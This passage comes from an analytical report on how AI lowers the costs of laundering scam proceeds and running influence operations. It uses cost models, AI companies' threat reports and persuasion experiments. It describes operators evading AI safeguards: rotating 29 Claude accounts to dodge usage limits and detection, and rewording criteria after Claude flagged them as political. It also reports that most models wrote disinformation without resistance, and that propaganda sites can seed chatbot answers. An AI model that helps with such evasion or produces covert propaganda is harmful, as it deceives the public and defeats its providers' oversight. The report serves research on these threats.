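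Criminals have been sending less of their money through the large exchanges, "potentially because exchanges can freeze funds", according to a Chainalysis passage quoted by CoinGeek. UNODC's Schantz told Seneviratne that criminal groups from other regions now use Southeast Asia's underground banks too. This suggests that those banks are not short of capacity.

Fees would be a more direct test, but the volume estimates don't include what launderers charged. If fees stayed low after a marketplace closed, that would mean launderers had spare capacity, while a jump would mean they were running short of it. The discount on "Black U" could be a similar signal, because it should widen when buyers worry more about freezes.

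In the worked example, the gang takes $200,000, so a 2% laundering fee costs it $4,000, the same as its conversations after AI has made them 90% cheaper. A 10% fee costs $20,000. AI can therefore make laundering one of the gang's larger expenses even if laundering itself doesn't change.

A large expense still isn't a bottleneck if the gang can afford it. The gang breaks even when the share of its takings that it loses to fees, freezes and refunds reaches

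1 − 75,000 / 200,000 = 62.5% before AI

1 − 39,000 / 200,000 = 80.5% after AI

Suppose the launderer charges 10% and nobody gets a refund. To put the gang out of business, police would have had to seize 58% of the remaining money before AI, and 78% afterwards. Cheaper conversation lets the gang survive larger losses during laundering, even though AI has hardly changed that stage.

Actual seizures are well below that. The American strike force on scam centres, created in November 2025, had restrained about $938 million by September 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). That is about 11% of what Americans lost to Southeast Asian scams over those ten months, if their losses continued at $10 billion a year. Some of the money was probably stolen in earlier years or from people in other countries,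 so the true share is likely to be lower. Measured against UNODC's estimate of losses across the region, the share is about 1%.

The need to launder money seems to limit fraud mainly while enforcement is disrupting the laundering, as when H-Pay's customers couldn't withdraw their money. Mule accounts may be a more lasting constraint, because each one needs a real person or a forged identity that gets past a bank's checks. But fraud continued in Hong Kong despite thousands of arrests of account holders in 2025, so gangs evidently kept finding replacements. Arrests can still make accounts more expensive, and scammers who take $70 at a time can't pay much for one.

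## Producing the content and running the staff of an influence operation

Influence operations spend their money on producing posts and articles, getting them seen, and paying the people who plan and supervise the work. Unlike fraud operations, they have no victims' payments to launder. A model can now write a post for a fraction of a cent, so most of what an operator still spends on text goes to paying people to check it.

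### The price of a post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what propagandists pay for short social media posts. Musser took wages from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, such as the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that posted about the 2016 American election. Writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and had to produce 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser drew a wage and an hourly output at random from these ranges thousands of times, divided the wage by the output each time, and got an average cost of 44 cents per post.

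A model was already far cheaper in 2023, when a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent at GPT-4's price. Musser used a range of 0.06 to 2.4 cents to allow for cheaper models and operators who run their own.

Most operators wouldn't publish everything a model writes, so in Musser's main scenario a person prompts the model and approves or lightly edits each draft. A usable post then costs

(w / (α × L) + IC) / p

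Here α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of usable drafts. The formula divides by p because the operator also pays for drafts that the reviewer rejects. Musser varied α between 2 and 10, based loosely on studies of programmers who use AI to suggest code.

This arrangement is cheaper than human writers if

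p > 1 / α + IC × L / w

On average, that means about 25% of drafts have to be usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. Even GPT-3, released in 2020, probably did better. In an experiment Musser cites, 16 of GPT-3's 18 propaganda articles were relevant to their intended point.

If 75% of drafts are usable, the operator saves about $3 million on ten million posts, or roughly 70%. The estimate ranges widely, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and writing speeds vary so much. Ten million posts is realistic for a government. Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets before Twitter removed them.

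### The same model at current prices

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The company's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs 10 cents and 50 cents at OpenAI's standard rate. Suppose the model reads 500 tokens of instructions for each post and writes 40. (Musser counted only the writing.) A draft then costs 0.56 cents with Astra and 0.007 cents with Luna. With Musser's average wages and speeds, the totals are:

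| How the posts are produced | Cost per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| Model drafts and person reviews, 2023 prices, 75% usable | 13.4 cents | $1.34 million |
| The same with GPT-6.2 Astra | 12.6 cents | $1.26 million |
| The same with GPT-6 Luna | 11.8 cents | $1.18 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, all drafts usable, person still reviews | 8.9 cents | $890,000 |
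| GPT-6.2 Astra, nobody reviews | 0.56 cents | $56,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, nobody reviews | 0.007 cents | $700 |

Going from 2023 model prices to Luna's makes the model almost free but lowers the cost of reviewed posts by only 12%, because the reviewer's time still costs 8.9 cents per draft, about 16 times what Astra costs per draft. The share of drafts that must be usable falls from 25% to 22% with Astra and 20% with Luna, but this drop hardly matters if the real share is far above these thresholds.

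Price increases don't matter much either. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, raised the peak price of its V4-Pro model from 87 cents to $3.96 per million tokens in August 2026, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). At the new peak rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, a draft costs 0.08 cents, still less than 1% of the cost of reviewing it.

An operator who wants to save more therefore has to spend less time on review. Better models help, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake can skim. Anthropic banned a Kenyan account that had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. If a person can check such a batch in ten minutes (an invented figure), review costs 1.8 cents per post at Musser's average wage, a fifth of the figure in the table. Campaigns that aim to drown out a conversation can skip review, because a few bad posts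 do them no harm. Review matters more for a persona that took months to build, because one strange sentence can expose it.

The wages Musser uses are from 2014 to 2022 and may be out of date. This would affect the dollar amounts more than the percentages, because higher wages make both writing and reviewing more expensive. The model also leaves out accounts and distribution, which Musser notes can cost more than the content.

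An AI company can raise the operator's costs by closing accounts, but not by much. Musser assumes that getting around a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. If the operator had no other model to use, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make human writers cheaper again. But if an open-weight model is 90% as good, bans can add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because above that the operator would switch models.

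For news articles, the price gap between people and models is even wider. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of producing ten articles a day for a month. A Chinese writing service that charges about $15 per article would cost $4,500. Google's Gemini would cost 30 cents, and running the open-weight model Llama 3 on a rented computer would cost $9. These figures don't include review. Paying someone Musser's average wage to spend five minutes reviewing each of the 300 articles would add $137, hundreds of times what Gemini costs.

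Williams and colleagues also tested whether people could tell when a model had written this kind of material. They had 13 models produce articles, social media profiles, posts and replies for a fictional campaign about British elections, and 2,340 people took part in the experiments. Participants mistook the output of most models released since 2022 for human writing more than half the time. On average, they judged text from Llama 3 and Gemini to be human more often than text written by people. Most of the models also complied with the requests without any effort to get around their safeguards.

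### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators published invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, alongside ordinary news meant to make the site look genuine. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

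Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on, they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles from other outlets. The researchers could date the change because one of the first rewritten articles ended with a note that GPT-3 had generated it.

After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues excluded the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that something else, such as the operators' budget or plans, may have changed at the same time.

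The more plausible explanation for the increase is that AI gave the operators more material to use. They could now take a neutral report and have GPT-3 give it the slant they wanted, or translate an article from Russian state media. Cheaper writing is an unlikely explanation, because they had been copying articles, which already cost almost nothing. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish, which would otherwise take an editor's time.

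Wack and colleagues also found that individual articles on the site mixed more topics. Average entropy per article, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it divides its attention among more of them, went from 0.29 to 0.45. This is their main evidence for concluding that the site covered a broader range of topics, but it doesn't show that, because a site with a thousand articles, each on a single different topic, would score zero.

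The evidence that the mix of topics changed is stronger. A program scored each article from 0 to 1 for mentioning guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83, while the average for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this change, or it may have come with the new sources.

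To test whether the articles had become less convincing, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The AI-written ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

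The operators hadn't written the earlier articles themselves, so the experiment in effect compared GPT-3 with the writers of RT and The Gateway Pundit. That makes the tie more impressive, especially for a model now several generations old. It also means the experiment didn't test whether AI writes better propaganda than an operation's own staff.

AI gave the operators text that didn't appear anywhere else. Investigators can find copied articles by searching for a sentence, but when Wack and colleagues searched for snippets of the rewritten articles, they found nothing. However, the operators published some articles with the model's notes still in them, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. The operators had skipped review, and a reviewer who read each article to the end would have caught these mistakes.

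### What a small team can produce

According to Anthropic, the French advertising agency LKM Company set up the web addresses for its roughly 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites through a single deployment. Claude wrote articles in a fixed format so that software could publish them automatically under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the sites' content.

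The agency published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Commissioning them at $15 each would have cost about $134,000. GPT-6.2 Astra could produce all of them for about $750, assuming it read 3,000 tokens and wrote 1,500 for each article. The ability to write in all those languages matters as much as the price, since an agency without AI would have needed writers or translators for each language.

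Cheap rewriting also suits a business with many clients. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically supported its government. This suggests that a client had an interest in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic couldn't identify one. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services.

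One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran an operation supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A custom program had Claude write batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic reports totals of at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which would take about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into audio and video and scheduled it for YouTube. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough for people in villages and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

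Williams and colleagues put the cost of 300 stories, the same number as here, at $4,500. Writers in rural Bangladesh would charge less, but one person would still have struggled to write and illustrate that many. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. If setting up each account took as much work as Musser assumes it takes to get around a ban, all 29 would cost about $200, even at Russian wages.

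Both cases show how much a few people can now produce, but we can't tell how much AI added because we don't know what the same people would have produced without it.

### Manuals, plans and staff appraisals

Influence operations also produce many internal documents. Anthropic banned accounts linked to three Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff had Claude write manuals on doctrine and on running campaigns, design sets of personas, and build databases of targets, including international officials and Iranian opposition figures. Claude also helped prepare planning documents for a ministry, including a nine-part portfolio of international influence projects and plans for organising the Supreme Leader's funeral.

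Anthropic judges that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office, but nobody outside these institutions knows how many people worked there before and after they started using Claude. Without AI, staff might never have written some of the documents, in which case it saved no wages on them. Still, the users kept returning to Claude for such work, so they must have found it useful.

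The Iranian operation still relied on people. The office in Khorasan Razavi ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh (Catapult), which used dozens of activists in several provinces to repackage the security services' public statements. Claude could write the activists' work manual and translate their material, but their personas supposedly had no links to the state. Real people with their own social circles may be better at keeping up that appearance than a new account.

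The Russian operation that used a radio station in the Central African Republic still employed human writers, and it used AI to help manage them. It had Claude write job descriptions and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Its local coordinator also had Claude score articles by the station's staff and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the criteria as political, the coordinator reworded them in neutral terms and kept using them.

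Members of another network, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, shared an AI agent that stored lists of approved sources and banned words. This let several people produce consistent material without briefing one another. But a committee still approved the work, and "content correctors" passed it on to managers. Their time is the review cost in Musser's formula. The MEK's leaders evidently cared enough about their political message to accept that cost.

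### What 300 people still do

The clearest evidence that AI hasn't replaced the staff of influence operations comes from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI banned. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and the user said they had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't verify most of these claims, but it found online activity that closely matched some of them.

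Writing posts for foreign platforms can't have kept 300 people busy. In one update, the user said their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. One of the Russian operations in Musser's model expected each employee to write 200 comments per shift. At that rate, 300 people could write 60,000 in one shift without AI. The user also described millions of posts on Chinese platforms, which would take much longer, but many of the more than 100 tactics in the reports involve little writing.

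Much of the work went into getting critics' accounts restricted. The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also said they had created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. AI agents could now do much of this, including arguing with him and filling in the complaint forms, though the operators would still need a supply of accounts that X hadn't banned.

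Other tasks depend on relationships. According to a status report, the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi asked influencers in Japan for support. A model can write the request, but influencers may want to know who is asking, or to be paid. If they agree, the operation gains an audience that already trusts the influencers, which it can't generate itself.

The most intimidating tactics relied on police powers. The reports describe the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of writing a pro-Taiwan post, and how officers might make false accusations about a critic to an employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters online as though they were genuine. AI could design the poster and identify the relatives, but a person had to put it up, and the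 threat works because the police can arrest people.

Influence operations may also employ more people than they need. Musser suggests that a government department whose importance depends on its headcount has little reason to adopt AI, and that overstaffing is hard to prove because the effects of propaganda are so hard to measure.

But Chinese security agencies do reduce their staff in some cases. Anthropic describes a unit gathering intelligence on religious affairs that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This was surveillance, not an influence operation, and the work was mostly reading and summarising, which AI can do from start to finish. The reason 300 people remain in a province's cyber special operations may be that so much of their work is of a different kind. The reports are from 2025, and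 AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the online part of the work may need fewer people by now.

Private operators also plan to spend money on people. Someone working for Rybar, the Russian network that "Fish Food" supplied with content, used ChatGPT to prepare proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The proposals included a network of local agents, large public events and paid articles in French-language media. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that the activities on the ground took place. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current price, generating a million posts without review would cost $5,600, less than 1% of that budget.

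## Reaching and persuading an audience

"Fish Food", the content farm that supplied the Russian network Rybar, once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 on an account with 827 followers.

ChatGPT wrote both tweets in the same batch, so AI authorship can't explain the difference in views. OpenAI thinks follower counts were the more likely cause. That fits the figures fairly well, although the larger account got 2,600 times as many views with only about 725 times as many followers. Its tweet got roughly 25 views for every 100 followers, perhaps because other users shared it, while the smaller account's got seven.

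However, the tweets had different wording and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so whoever distributed them may have given the best one to the biggest account. The batch contained no human-written tweets, so we can't tell whether those would have done better. A view also means only that the tweet appeared on someone's screen.

An operator could try to make up for small accounts by posting more. At 57 views each, about 2,600 tweets would get 150,000 views. GPT-6.2 Astra could write them for about $15 if nobody reviewed them, and 132 accounts posting 20 times a day could publish them in one day. But a new account starts with no followers rather than 827, and many of the views might come from the same people or from other fake accounts.

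Platforms also remove accounts that behave like this. The operator of the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi reported that the campaign lost almost 200 social media accounts in its first few days. The YouTube videos OpenAI found from the campaign had at most four views, and the most-viewed meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108, though OpenAI probably didn't find everything the campaign posted.

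### How recent operations reached people

In May 2024, Ben Nimmo said AI didn't help influence operations overcome their main challenge, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published that month, scored above Category Two on his Breakout Scale, but several later operations have scored higher. The ratings below come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

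| Operation | Main route to an audience | Signs of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Fake X accounts | Little or no engagement | One |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Fake X accounts and local influencers | None found | One |
| MEK network (Iranian opposition) | The group's own television, radio and social media | Unknown | Two |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | X and Telegram accounts, some very popular | Over 150,000 views for one tweet | Top of Three |
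| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | Argentine news sites | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts | Low Four |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | African news sites | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page | Low Four |
| Central African Republic (Russia) | FM radio and local news outlets | Daily broadcasts, no listener figures | Four |
| State media newsrooms (Russia) | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | About 2,000 views for one matched post | Not rated |
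| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Front research centre and forged leaks | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

In the table, news outlets seem to work better than social media partly because of how the scale is defined. The scale doesn't measure audience size. The MEK network rates only Category Two, despite having satellite television and radio, because its material stayed within its own outlets.

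The ratings also don't show that AI has made distribution easier since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, and the operations in the highest categories relied on journalists, broadcasters or researchers to reach people.

Some operators who depend on social media know about the problem. In June 2026, OpenAI described a second Chinese campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", which it did not rate separately. The operators, probably employees of a private company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They posted comments and comic strips on X alongside links to real news stories.

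In an internal report, the campaign's operators analysed how Facebook's groups, hashtags, recommendations and advertising tools could help them reach new people. They proposed combining paid advertisements with personas that posted about everyday life, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook banned the first ones. They used ChatGPT to polish such reports and to write code for managing accounts. The campaign still got little authentic engagement.

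### Getting past an editor

An operation without followers can reach a news outlet's readers by getting an article published there. "No Bell" published articles on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

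The articles accused a German arms manufacturer of evading export controls and praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic. The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one article in which someone had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence, so its editors can't have checked the text very carefully.

The operation "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its operators worked from several countries, and at least one was for hire. They created Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, then posted fake comments under their own articles. After Rolling Stone's Argentine edition called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", they attacked the magazine in comments on its posts about music. Regional news sites published some of the operation's articles,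 but OpenAI doesn't know how the operators got them accepted.

The best evidence that AI can help with this route comes from "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

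Fluent writing probably made the pitches more convincing, so here AI may have improved distribution as well as production. But between July 2025 and October 2026 only about six articles appeared a month, fewer than one per fake journalist, and some were republications. ChatGPT could have produced a hundred articles in an afternoon, so something else must have limited the operators, most likely how many articles editors would take from unknown writers.

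### Radio stations and newsrooms

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station years before it used Claude. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, according to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner that Anthropic cites. A Russian-speaking coordinator in the capital, Bangui, later used Claude to turn talking points against France and the local opposition into scripts that sounded as if Central African journalists had written them. Telegram channels and local news outlets also spread the material.

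Claude refused the operation's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The coordinator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The coordinator also used Claude to forge government documents from original design files.

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users worked for Russian state media or supplied it with content. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Related outlets then repeated the same story, which made it appear independently confirmed. The editor also promoted fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user, who worked for a state-owned outlet, wrote captions and voiceover scripts for live television, at least one of which aired.

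In these newsrooms, Claude did the work of a sub-editor and let one employee produce far more than before. The outlets reached their audience through their established channels. Anthropic says the cases that used state media had the widest authentic reach of its nine influence cases. This is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. The only view count given for the four accounts is about 2,000, for one Telegram post, and Anthropic doesn't know how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

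### "Dark Clark" and its unwitting researchers

"Dark Clark", the operation with OpenAI's highest rating, used ChatGPT mainly for office work. It ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled the centre through an invented person named Mia Clark. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by its unwitting local employees. Genuine research on a neutral subject would have made the centre more credible than a website full of AI-written articles.

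The operators' real aims were mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to write campaign content. But Antoniuk reports that they had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked papers and write the words for audio clips, and that some of this material later spread on the internet. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

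AI may therefore have contributed to the part of the operation that attracted the most attention. But a forged leak doesn't need many variants, and skilled forgers have long worked without AI. The Category Five rating is also better evidence that the claims spread than that people believed them, since many people may have first heard of them through a denial.

Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators' messages to their superior linked Russia to campaigns that investigators hadn't previously attributed to it. OpenAI did not name the organisation behind "Dark Clark" but saw signs of a connection to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence operations. Anthropic also linked the radio operation in Bangui to Politology. If both companies are right, the same organisation ran two of the most successful operations in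 the table, and it had years of experience before ChatGPT existed.

A campaign that uses a front institution can still reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied the partnership. Most of the posts got few views, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

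### How much a conversation changes people's minds

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. Experiments can't answer that question because researchers pay people to take part, so the results only show what happens once a message has someone's attention.

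*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by 11.8 points.

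Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. The conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its message, which means that the message shifted opinions by about

2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 points

A 200-word text had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. This matters because most influence operations publish posts and articles rather than talk with their readers. A post of that length can persuade people who read all of it, but most people who see it on X presumably won't finish it.

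The experiments also suggest which operators can get this effect:

- **Smaller models:** Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and sent the best one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, as much as an older version of GPT-4o. An operator banned by OpenAI could use such a model on an ordinary computer.
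- **Facts and evidence:** telling a model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim went with a gain of 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.
- **Personal details:** adapting the conversation to the participant's views and background added only 0.43 points on average. The voter profiles that the Istanbul firm compiled for Malaysia may therefore have been more useful for deciding whom to approach than for choosing what to say.

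### AI against expert persuaders

For a propagandist, how AI compares with human staff matters more than how it compares with no persuasion at all. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran text conversations about ten British policy issues. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers offered large bonuses to most of the human persuaders, and the debaters also chose the issues and prepared in advance.

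| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters (43 of the original 56) had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

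AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

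A covert operation that poses as an ordinary person has to limit how much it writes and how fast, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. An AI that kept to human limits still matched the coached debaters, which makes it about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and few troll farms can hire debaters that skilled.

The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade participants to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by seven pence. Persuading people to donate is closer to a scammer's task than persuading them to install an app, though the sums were tiny and the charity was well known.

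The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the change from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, among people who replied when contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A propagandist who wants to change votes would therefore have to talk to people shortly before the election or keep going back to them. Fading matters less to a scammer, who only needs the victim to stay persuaded until they pay.

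### What it costs to change a mind

Researchers pay people to chat, but a propagandist has to find willing people. Suppose an advertisement brings in a willing person for $10, about what the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz paid per inquiry for his test scam. Suppose also that a human persuader earns $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's pay range for Russian propagandists, and spends 14 minutes on each conversation. The AI costs come from GPT-6.2 Astra's current price and the message lengths in the experiment.

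| Persuader | Finding the person | Conversation | Effect in points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | $10 | $1.28 | 4.7 | $2.40 |
| AI posing as a person | $10 | $0.06 | 9.7 | $1.04 |
| AI with long, fast replies | $10 | $0.18 | 12.9 | $0.79 |

(A point means moving one person's opinion by one point out of 100.)

AI posing as a person cuts the cost per point by more than half, mostly because it is more persuasive than an ordinary person. If it were only equally persuasive, cheaper labour would still reduce the cost per point to $2.14, a saving of 11%.

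Once the operator uses AI, the conversation makes up less than 1% of the cost. Making the model free would save six cents per person, while finding people for $5 instead of $10 would halve the cost per point. Talking to a million people would cost about $10 million, almost all of it for advertising. The operator would also have to find a million people who want to discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, each point that remains after ten months would cost about $7.

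Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion, because pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

### Personas that build their own audience

This calculation assumes the operator has to buy access to each person. AI agents might avoid this cost by joining online groups and making friends there over several months. If ten members of a 50-person group were AI personas that agreed with one another, the others might conclude that most people shared those views. No single post would need to go viral. The experiments above could not have measured this effect, because each participant talked to one persuader at a time.

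The MEK network came closest to this. It had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved. The network also compiled profiles of people inside Iran from more than 500 social media channels, and sent an invented news headline to over 30 of the activist's contacts at once.

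Private messages barely affect a Breakout Scale rating, so the network's Category Two rating may understate its effect on the people it messaged. These people knew the man it impersonated, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. The agent could imitate his writing convincingly, but the network reached them by stealing his identity.

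New personas have to earn trust themselves. The week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues suggests that an AI agent can do this with someone who has agreed to chat every day. Personas in a real group would also have to avoid bans and get other members to reply. The personas in the "Trolling Stone" operation mostly commented on the operation's own articles, where they had few real people to influence. But they posted prepared comments in batches and didn't try to make friends, so their failure is weak evidence of what better agents could do.

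Some operations need only a very small audience. The actor whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under the borrowed identity of a real Sudanese organisation. The actor deliberately left the Emirates out of both speeches. Convincing a few diplomats could matter more than 150,000 views on X, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached them.

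### Propaganda in chatbot answers

Propaganda sites might also reach people through chatbots. When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, it may use a fake news site as a source. The site then doesn't need followers of its own, because the user already trusts the chatbot.

The French agency LKM designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, which could also make a chatbot more likely to find them. Counting likes and reposts wouldn't measure this kind of reach. The Russian state media outlets repeated one another's stories, and a chatbot might mistake several copies of a claim for independent confirmation.

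How well this works probably depends on the subject. A fake article about an American election has to compete with thousands of real ones. An invented scandal about a little-known official may have no competition, because no reliable outlet has written about it. The number of people who see the false answer is

People reached = people who ask × share of answers that repeat the claim

The share is probably highest for obscure subjects, which few people ask about. An operator can first spread a rumour on social media so that more people ask a chatbot whether it is true, but the operator then still needs an audience on social media.

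The same formula explains why a researcher who asks a chatbot about a false claim in the propagandists' own words will find more propaganda than one who asks a general question about the news. Asking about a specific claim tests how the chatbot handles a rumour the user has already heard. General questions are a better guide to how often it introduces people to one. Researchers also have to read the answers, because a chatbot may cite a propaganda site to say that the site's story is false.

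## What loss figures say about AI's contribution

Fraud leaves a better record than propaganda, because many victims report what they lost. If AI had greatly expanded fraud, losses should have grown faster once language models became widely available, and fastest in the scams that involve the most writing. The national figures don't clearly show either pattern.

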